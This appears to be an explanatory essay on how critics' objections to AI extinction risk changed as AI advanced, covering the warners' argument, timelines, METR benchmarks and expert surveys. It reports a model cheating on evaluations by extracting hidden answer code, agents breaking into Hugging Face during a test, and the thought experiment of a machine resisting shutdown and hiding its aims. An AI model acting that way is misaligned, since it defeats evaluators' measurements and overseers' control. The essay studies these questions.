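# How critics' arguments against AI risk changed as AI advanced

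## What the critics were answering, and how AI changed meanwhile

Some scientists and philosophers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human power, and that this possibility deserves action now. This is the AI risk claim, and the people who argue for it are warners (opponents often call them "doomers"). Critics hold that the claim is false, premature or harmful to promote, though many of them worry a good deal about other harms from AI. The two sides have argued for decades. Critics used to reply usually that such machines were impossible, very far off, or easy to switch off. As AI improved, it became common to argue that the danger is industry hype, that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage AI already does, and that warnings help large companies obtain rules that suit them.

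Critics may change their arguments because they have learned something, or they may keep the same conclusion and find new arguments for it as the old ones fail. To tell which happened, the reader needs to know who made each reply, what it denies, and what AI systems could do at the time.

### The claim in five steps

The warners' argument runs roughly like this:

1. Machines could surpass people at nearly all mental work.
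2. They could do so soon enough to matter.
3. Such machines might pursue ends that nobody wanted.
4. People might fail to stop them.
5. The matter therefore deserves work and rules now.

The case for step one is mostly physical. Brains are arrangements of matter that think, and the physicist Stephen Hawking argued that no law of physics rules out arrangements that compute better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form, listed some advantages computers have over brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles a second, and anyone can copy a program exactly. By "superintelligence" he meant an intellect far better than people at virtually every kind of thinking. Human-level AI is less demanding, since it only has to do most mental work about as well as people can. Many people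 who warn about AI risk treat it as the critical threshold because of an argument the British statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is itself mental work, so a machine better than people at all mental work would design better machines than people do, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

"Soon enough to matter" compares when such machines will arrive with how long people need to prepare for them. If making them safe took forty years of research, a machine fifty years away would already be a reason to begin, but one two centuries away would not. Two people who agree on the arrival date can therefore disagree about step two.

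The third step doesn't require the machine to be malicious. Engineers may build in a different goal from the one they intended. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which uses up the Earth's resources doing so. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable machine would have a reason to resist shutdown. In Bostrom's version, the machine hides its aims until nobody can stop it, which is one way step four could come true.

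Step five is a judgement about what to do, and it does not follow from the other four alone. It also depends on useful work being possible now and being worth more than whatever it displaces. Someone can accept step five without being certain of the other four. Suppose they give the first four steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The product is 0.048, or about one in twenty, and people in the debate call a number like this p(doom). This person thinks two of the four steps are more likely false than true, but may still think a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe calls for laws. A critic can therefore weaken the claim a good deal without refuting it, and evidence about AI can raise or lower the same probabilities.

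The older objections concern those numbers. Critics who say that human-level machines are impossible deny step one. Critics who say that the machines are far off deny step two, and critics who say that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine deny step four. Any of these, if right, takes away most of the case for acting now. Step three has its opponents too: the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a machine would have no wish to preserve itself unless somebody programmed one in. (Published lists of sceptical arguments run much longer still.)

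The newer objections don't dispute most of this argument. Critics who call extinction talk a distraction can grant that the first four steps might be true. They deny step five, because they think attention is scarce and present harms, such as biased decisions, disinformation, surveillance and lost work, deserve it more. Critics who warn of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, usually deny only half of step five, since they object to the rules but may accept the research. The charge of hype is harder to place. Sometimes it is a point about motive, that companies gain when the public believes their products are powerful enough to be dangerous, and sometimes it is a factual claim that the systems are much weaker than advertised, which is close to the old objection that human-level machines are far off. A bad motive doesn't make any of the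 five steps false, but it does affect how far to take the speaker's word for them.

### Who was arguing

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler raised the idea that machines might take control, and in 1951 Alan Turing said that people should expect it at some stage. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it stayed docile, but he didn't call for action, so he never made the full AI risk claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, did make it, and the research institute he co-founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made controlling superintelligence its main subject. Bostrom's book brought the argument to a wide readership, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argued for it among his colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,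 whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, did not publicly join those warning of the risk until 2023.

The critics have never formed a single group. In October 2023 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders tried to sort the public debate into three factions in *AI Risks* (2023), an essay first published in the *New York Times* and then on the blog Schneier on Security. The factions were "doomsayers", "reformers" who care about harms already under way, and "warriors" who speak of national security and competition with China. The sorting is partisan, since Schneier and Sanders largely side with the reformers, but it separates people whom the word "critic" lumps together. A slightly different division works better for the six objections.

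Technical critics work on AI or robotics and dispute the warners' account of what machines can or will do. They include the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and LeCun. Schneier and Sanders cite Brooks for the view that the dangers will not be sudden and that people will have time to change course, which responds to step four. The careful versions of most older objections come from this group.

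The critics concerned with present harms did not start from the question of whether human-level AI was feasible. Cathy O'Neil, Safiya Umoja Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, spent years documenting discrimination by automated systems in areas such as policing and hiring. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job there in a dispute over the risks of ever-larger language models. This work does not depend on human-level machines being impossible or distant, and many of these critics had never said they were. When they called warnings of extinction a distraction in 2023, they were not abandoning an earlier argument about feasibility.

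The last camp is people in business and politics who oppose slowing AI down. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the company Inflection AI, held that accelerating technology was the answer to society's problems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with him, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

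Individuals cross these lines as well. Schneier signed the extinction statement in May 2023, five months before he wrote against the doomsayers. The mix of public objections can also change without anyone changing their mind. If ChatGPT brought thousands of new people into the argument with objections about power and money, the older objections would become a smaller share of the total even if every technical critic still held them.

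### From Bostrom's book to the end of 2026

When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, no existing system could hold a general conversation or write a working program on request. The first large public appeal, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, followed within months. The institute, a nonprofit with Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk on its scientific advisory board, drafted the letter, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico and published it on 12 January 2015. More than 150 people signed at first. They asked for research on checking that engineers have built a system correctly, checking that it was the right system to build, securing it against attack, and keeping the ability to correct it afterwards. The physicist Max Tegmark used the letter to look for common ground with people such as Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage of the risks was hurting the field.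 Etzioni signed. A critic could do so consistently because the letter was mainly a request for research.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a system trained to predict text. Stronger appeals soon followed. In March 2023 the same institute published a letter calling for a halt to advanced AI training until governments could regulate it properly. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Over a hundred professors of AI signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was kept short to draw the broadest possible agreement, so it gave no date, mechanism or policy. Within two weeks critics had answered that the companies profit from seeming more advanced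 than they are, that known risks should come first, and that the signatories might be after favourable regulation. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

So the demands in step five grew. The best-known appeals were for research in 2015, a pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025. This may explain part of the shift in the critics' replies, since it makes little sense to complain about regulatory capture when the other side is asking for research grants.

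The most cited measure of the systems themselves comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the "50% time horizon", the time people typically take over tasks that a given model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and ran the models on the same set. For each model it then fits the curve log(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*, where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* = 1/2. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes, and it will fail at half of the tasks that take people two hours.

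GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds on an early version of the suite, and GPT-3.5, the family behind the first ChatGPT, had one of 36 seconds. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the revised suite that METR (2026) released in January 2026. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times the horizon of GPT-4, which came out a little over three years earlier.

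METR's headline time horizons require only 50% success, which is a low standard of reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, METR estimated 14.5 hours at 50% success (a figure it later lowered) and only about one hour at 80%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recomputed the horizons for 26 models without assuming that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was at the bottom of that flat range. Roughly the first ninefold of the rise since then was therefore easier to achieve, while the remaining thirtyfold or so is in the range where difficulty rises as METR assumed.

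By mid-2026 the suite was also running short of long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the highest rate it had detected in any public model on its standard agent set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Metavert gives the resulting horizons as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR regards none of these figures as robust. The cheating makes the model's capability harder to measure, but it is also evidence for step three, because it shows, on a small scale, a system reaching a target by means its makers had ruled out. In July, OpenAI's agents (systems that take many actions with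 little supervision) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that progress is still exponential on work that a computer can check but lags on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. They did see improvement, with the newest models "borderline above the bar" compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

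Company figures show the same trend at lower levels. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take humans two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore somewhere near two to four hours, months after METR had measured 16 hours or more on its suite. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam builds a sceptical case on this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), arguing that test suites favour tidy tasks with clear right answers and that the distance between real work and the forecasts is widening. He is persuasive about the level. His case on speed is weaker, since OpenAI's success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, though his own comparison uses the stricter standard of 80% success,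 where he finds much slower growth. He is still objecting to step two, but his objection is much narrower than the claim that such machines are centuries away.

Good's loop, in which machines improve machines, matters most for step two, and the evidence on it is recent and partly hidden. The Indian Express reports that after an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still direct the work. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but that number comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speed. Readers cannot check much of the other evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in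 October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

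## The objections that human-level machines are impossible or far off

Critics who say that human-level machines are not coming may mean that no machine could ever think, that today's methods won't produce one, that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, or that the day is too distant to matter. When people run these claims together, a good reply to one misses another. Hawking's point that brains are arrangements of matter answers someone who thinks machines can't think, but not someone who expects human-level machines in 2150. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified the objections in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He is hardly neutral, since he likens the objectors to people who deny climate change, but he put "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the technical objections and "Too Far" among the objections about priorities. The second placement seems right, because "too far"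 is advice about what to work on, so it needs both a date and a reason why a danger at that date can wait.

### No machine could think

Alan Turing collected the objections of principle in 1950, in the paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test. He answered nine of them, from the theological (God gives souls only to people) to one about telepathy. One of the nine rests on mathematics, and the physicist Roger Penrose gave it its fullest form in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It goes like this:

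1. Suppose that a consistent computer program F captures everything a human mathematician can prove.
2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that for any such program there is a statement of arithmetic, G, which is true but which F cannot prove.
3. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true.
4. So the mathematician knows something that F cannot prove, and F did not capture the mathematician's abilities after all.

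Most logicians who have written about the argument reject step 3. Gödel's theorem shows that G is true *if* F is consistent, so the mathematician has to know that F is consistent to see that G is true. People may be unable to know this about a vast program that describes their own reasoning. Turing had already replied in 1950 that nobody had proved human minds free of the limits that Gödel found in machines. Even if Penrose is right, his argument applies only to digital computers, and he allows that some other physical device might do what brains do.

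The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, first in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that skilled people rely on know-how rather than rules. He thought this know-how came from having a body and growing up among other people, and that nobody could ever write all of it down. Dreyfus was mostly attacking programs that worked by explicit rules, and he was largely right about those. The approach stalled, and researchers moved to systems that learn from examples, such as ChatGPT, which can hold a conversation although nobody wrote down the rules for one. His argument held up less well as a claim about all computers.

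These arguments lost ground because the AI risk claim depends on very little of what they deny, not because a machine passed some test. A machine that plans, writes code and persuades people well enough could be dangerous whether or not it understands anything. No test score could refute Penrose, who agrees that computers can prove hard theorems inside a formal system. Some critics still reject the prospect of human-level or smarter machines outright. The computer scientist Cal Newport did so in the title of *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, though he ended by saying that he objected to the eccentric way a few companies pursue AI and that AI progress itself could continue.

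### Present methods cannot get there

Turing also answered people who listed things a machine would never do, such as have a sense of humour or learn from experience. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were small and built for one purpose. Some critics of language models reason similarly, but from much better evidence.

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a set of mistakes by GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. In one example, a thirsty person pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person is dead. Another of Marcus's problems asks how many trophies are on a table if there were two and one more is added. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and argues for the AI risk claim, recalls that GPT-2 and GPT-3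 both got such sums wrong.

The reasoning behind the examples was that a language model learns which words tend to follow which. On this view, it can write fluent sentences but learns nothing about trophies, tables or juice, so it fails when the answer depends on the objects and can't be guessed from the wording. Training on more text would make the sentences smoother without fixing the failures. In 2022 Alexander argued the opposite, that larger models would stop making these mistakes. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in the same exchange, guessed that they would not. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and added the trophies correctly.

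A critic can fairly say that one corrected sum proves little, since a problem that Marcus publishes may end up in the next model's training text. But the improvement went far beyond his list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of researchers under Bengio, reports that leading models now score above PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It also describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. That result damages the inference from failure to incapacity more than GPT-4's success does, because the models improved without growing. What a model gets wrong under one way of asking sets a floor under its ability and says little about the ceiling. (The report adds that researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are, which should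 worry forecasters on both sides.)

Marcus's claim was partly about method, though, and the method has changed. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of past forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four sources of progress: pretraining (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts), extra computation while the model works on an answer, and software that lets it act as an agent. Nobody has shown that pretraining alone would have got this far, so Marcus may be right that larger text predictors were never going to be enough. But it doesn't follow that human-level machines are far off, because companies added the other methods within a few years.

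Yann LeCun makes the best-known surviving argument about method. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons, which he has given in talks since 2023, is that errors accumulate as a language model produces its answer piece by piece. If each piece has a chance *e* of leading the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays right is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces stays right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces almost never does. His other reason is that text contains too little information about the physical world, so machines will need to learn from sight and action to predict what their own actions will do.

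The calculation is correct, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that a model cannot recover from an error. Models do recover when they check their work, run their code and try again, and the growth in METR's time horizons would be hard to explain if they didn't. The point about the physical world is stronger, since the tests on which models have improved fastest mostly involve text and code. But LeCun does not deny step one. He thinks machines will surpass people by another route, so his view delays the danger only if that route takes a long time.

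A milder position treats language models as important but not as developing minds. In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call them remarkably good statistical models of human language, including code, which people can rig up to produce rough approximations of reasoning. They say stories of paper-clip machines aren't weird enough and that the real futures will be messier. As an argument about AI risk, this depends heavily on their claim that the models "loosely" resemble human reasoning. A looser resemblance weakens the case for step one of the argument for AI risk, but how loose it is still has to be measured.

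### Intelligence is not one quantity

Pinker's main objection would hold even if every model improved every year. He set it out again in an open letter to Alexander in September 2026, and Alexander quotes it in his reply. It has these parts:

1. Warners picture intelligence as an amount, and draw a line from animals through dull and clever people to AI and on to something all-knowing.
2. Any intelligent system is really a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly.
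3. Any such system is also limited by what it can learn about the world, and it can learn that only by observation and experiment.
4. So there is no line to extend, and no point on it called "superintelligence".

The best-known reply to the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity is a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, "On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines", which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size isn't a single quantity either, since a snake can be many feet long but only a few inches high, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing in it. Alexander uses the paper as a reply, and so does *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to two other critics by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress. The joke works because the premises about size are true but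 the conclusion is absurd, as a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any measure. A vague word can still have clear cases, and people who warn about AI risk expect future machines to be a clear case of "smarter than human".

The parody shows that the step from "not one quantity" to "no such thing as more" is invalid. It doesn't show that machine intelligence behaves like the size of ships. For that Alexander turns to evidence, citing Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests, covering grammar, general knowledge, programming and more. Roughly, one can give each model *m* a single number *g<sub>m</sub>* and approximate its score on test *b* as

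score = *c<sub>b</sub>* + *w<sub>b</sub>* × *g<sub>m</sub>*

where *c<sub>b</sub>* and *w<sub>b</sub>* belong to the test and are the same for every model. The simple formula leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained. On a typical test this amounts to a correlation of about 0.9 between the single number and the scores, so someone who knows how a model did on one group of tests can guess fairly well how it will do on the rest. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar idea in its capabilities index. Alexander adds that psychologists have found general factors of this kind in people, rats and primates.

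This is decent evidence against a strong version of premise 2, on which skill at one thing would tell us nothing about skill at another. But the factor comes from comparing models with each other. Newer models were trained with more computation and data than older ones, so anything that improves with computation and data will rise together. The comparison doesn't show that people fit the same pattern. A model may beat doctoral scientists at exam questions and still fail half of the long software jobs that METR sets it, a mix of abilities unlike any human scientist's.

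Warnings about AI risk don't depend on people being on that line, however. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, like the definitions in surveys of experts, compares machine and human task by task. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the machine's ability at task *i* and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the human's, the machine is "smarter than humans" when *a<sub>i</sub>* > *h<sub>i</sub>* for every *i*, or nearly every one. This condition is clear and doesn't require adding up abilities across tasks. To meet it for every task, a machine must overtake people at the last one, so forecasts of the date depend on whichever task is hardest for the machine. This is one reason the forecasts vary so much.

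Put this way, Pinker's premise 2 is the claim that machines will stay behind people at some important tasks for a very long time. Alexander grants that present systems are uneven, but argues that if they keep improving, even their weakest abilities will eventually pass ours, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect progress to level off just below the human level. He's right that a plateau there would be an odd coincidence. Still, different abilities could stop improving at different levels for different reasons, and the condition fails if even one important ability stays below the human level.

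Premise 3 holds up best, because thinking faster does not supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The AI Futures Project replies that machines may learn more from each observation than they do now. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, while self-driving cars took decades, so machines could improve a great deal before reaching any physical limit. ChatGPT also already has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. This reply counts against the idea that machines must always learn as slowly as they do today, but it doesn't shorten a drug trial, which lasts as long as patients take to respond. Pinker's objection therefore still applies to stories in which a machine reasons its way to new physics overnight and takes over the world within hours. The writer Richard Hanania, who exchanged emails with Pinker after writing an article on diminishing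 returns to intelligence, has the similar worry that even if intelligence is a quantity, each additional unit may bring less benefit.

None of this protects much against a machine that uses knowledge people already have. Breaking into computers, copying software and persuading people require few new experiments. The unevenness that Pinker stresses also makes "superintelligence" a poor warning sign, since a system could be far better than people at hacking, and so dangerous, while still being unable to do many things a child can do.

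### Too far off to matter

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, told reporters at a conference in California that there might be killer robots in the far future. He said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The remark became the standard short form of the objection, combining the claim that the danger is remote with the suggestion that working on it now would be silly.

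Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which convenes a panel of experts every few years, published its first report in September 2016. The panel found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It said that nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals and that nobody was likely to in the near future. The panel was right about imminence, but its forecast about goals looks weaker ten years later, because AI agents now pursue an objective for hours at a time, though people still set the objective.

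The same month, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a poll in *MIT Technology Review*. He had asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. Eighty fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that, according to 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

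That addition combines people who think superintelligence is impossible with people who may have expected it in 2045. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine that a danger more than 25 years away could still deserve attention now, and that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Each fellow could also choose only one answer, so a fellow who saw a 10% chance within a decade but thought a later date more likely had no way to report the 10%. Another 2016 survey, by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasting, asked machine-learning researchers for probabilities. They gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine. The AI Impacts definition was less demanding than Bostrom's, so the two surveys don't contradict each other, but asking for probabilities showed a short-term risk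 that Etzioni's format could not capture.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that work on AI risk should not wait even if human-level AI was far off. He imagined that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. People would not wait until 2068 to start work, he argued, because they could not know in advance how long a solution would take. He also offered a different Mars analogy, in which people were planning to move humanity there without having considered what everyone would breathe. He argued that this was closer to the situation because the AI industry was spending a great deal of money to reach human-level AI.

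The asteroid comparison assumes a certain impact, but the argument still works if, as a critic may object, AI is not on a known course. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that dangerous machines arrive within *t* years, and suppose that preparing for them takes *L* years. The chance of being too late is *F*(*L*) for someone who begins today and *F*(*L* + *w*) for someone who waits *w* years first, so waiting is harmless only if the two are nearly equal. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. By those estimates, if preparation took four years, waiting twenty years from 2023 would raise the chance of being too late from 10% to 50%.

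Ng's defenders have one more premise to fall back on, which is that early work is useless because nobody yet knows what the machines will be like. Yampolskiy lists it separately, as "AI Safety Can't be Done Today". It was a serious argument in 2015, when few people expected the leading systems of the next decade to be text predictors. But some early work did carry over. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them on safety teams, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, and OpenAI later used that technique to make ChatGPT follow instructions. (It also helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success, which is not quite what a safety researcher would ask for.)

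### The experts' dates

The inference was always weak unless the date was very distant, and the forecast dates have moved. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to "think feasibility, not adoption". A second question concerns the full automation of labour, which AI Impacts defines as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than workers. The table gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50%.

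| When the researchers answered | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The last row comes from a survey round that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

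The date by which survey respondents expected high-level machine intelligence barely moved in the six years before ChatGPT. It moved twelve years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release, and another five years earlier in the following year. Respondents in 2024 expected it in 18 years, compared with 45 years for those surveyed in 2016.

The last column of the table shows why I would not rely on any single date. A machine that does every task better than people can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the 2024 respondents put the date for every occupation 56 years after the date for every task. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among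 the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to work in it. The survey may also be biased the other way, because it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. The direction of change since 2022 is more reliable than the dates, because both questions show it and their wording stayed nearly the same.

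Other experts still expect human-level machines much later. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a system that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates assume that such a system arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of such a system by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%), so their even-odds date is somewhat later.

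The strict definition can't fully explain the difference. AI Impacts set a lower standard for each job but included physical work, and its respondents still gave an earlier date, even though they were surveyed well over a year before the other group. It seems more likely that the two groups disagree.

Todd compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less, and the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Todd has a stake in the answer, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he judged his own forecasts too slow as well. Forecasters who expected the fastest progress have also been wrong. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research in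 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and by July they had revised this to about 75%. They had overestimated progress, but by much less than most people had underestimated it.

The group then moved its dates closer again. According to the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references, the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all. So in the same year, some reasonable people expected the decisive change within a few months and others in a quarter of a century. Few people now give a date remote enough to justify Ng's comparison. Even a median of 2050 falls within the working lives of people now at university.

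### Near machines, slow effects

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed successor to the objection that human-level machines are too far off, though it says little about when they will arrive. The essay drew so much attention that Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, after it. They wrote in the newsletter that the new name reflects a move from AI's present effects towards its medium-term future.

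In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: invention, in which researchers develop a method such as the language model; innovation, in which companies build products on it, such as a code editor; and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its use, so their conclusion would stand even if research became arbitrarily fast.

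They have evidence that AI is adopted slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because each improvement had to wait for safe driving on real roads. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

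The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious adopters, while the least cautious determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to adopt a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask a chatbot without its permission. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show that individuals can bypass their institutions, but they don't measure how much of anyone's work AI does, which was the point about working hours.

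The other half of the reply, which matters more for AI risk, is that the most important users in the AI Futures Project's scenario are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces. An AI company that uses its own models to design better ones doesn't have to persuade an outside institution, such as a hospital, to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's share of AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which machines take over their own improvement. The AI Futures Project agrees but doesn't find this reassuring, since a very steep exponential curve is also gradual. It expects self-improvement to take hold within two to ten years of when it was writing.

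Some people who warn about AI risk accept much of the argument about diffusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He separately gives an even chance that it will take more than ten years for AI to actually do half of that work. The two forecasts are compatible because AI could be able to do the work years before employers use it widely.

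The dispute is therefore about where the danger starts. If it starts when millions of people hand decisions to AI, slow adoption gives people more time to respond, and the evidence for slow adoption is good. If it can start inside the company that builds the system, the pace of adoption hardly matters. The events of 2026 at least partly support the second possibility. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, and the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic concerned models used by the company's own staff. For danger inside a laboratory, Narayanan and Kapoor have a different argument. They think people can keep a powerful system under control without first making sure that it has the right goals.

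## The objection that a dangerous machine could be switched off

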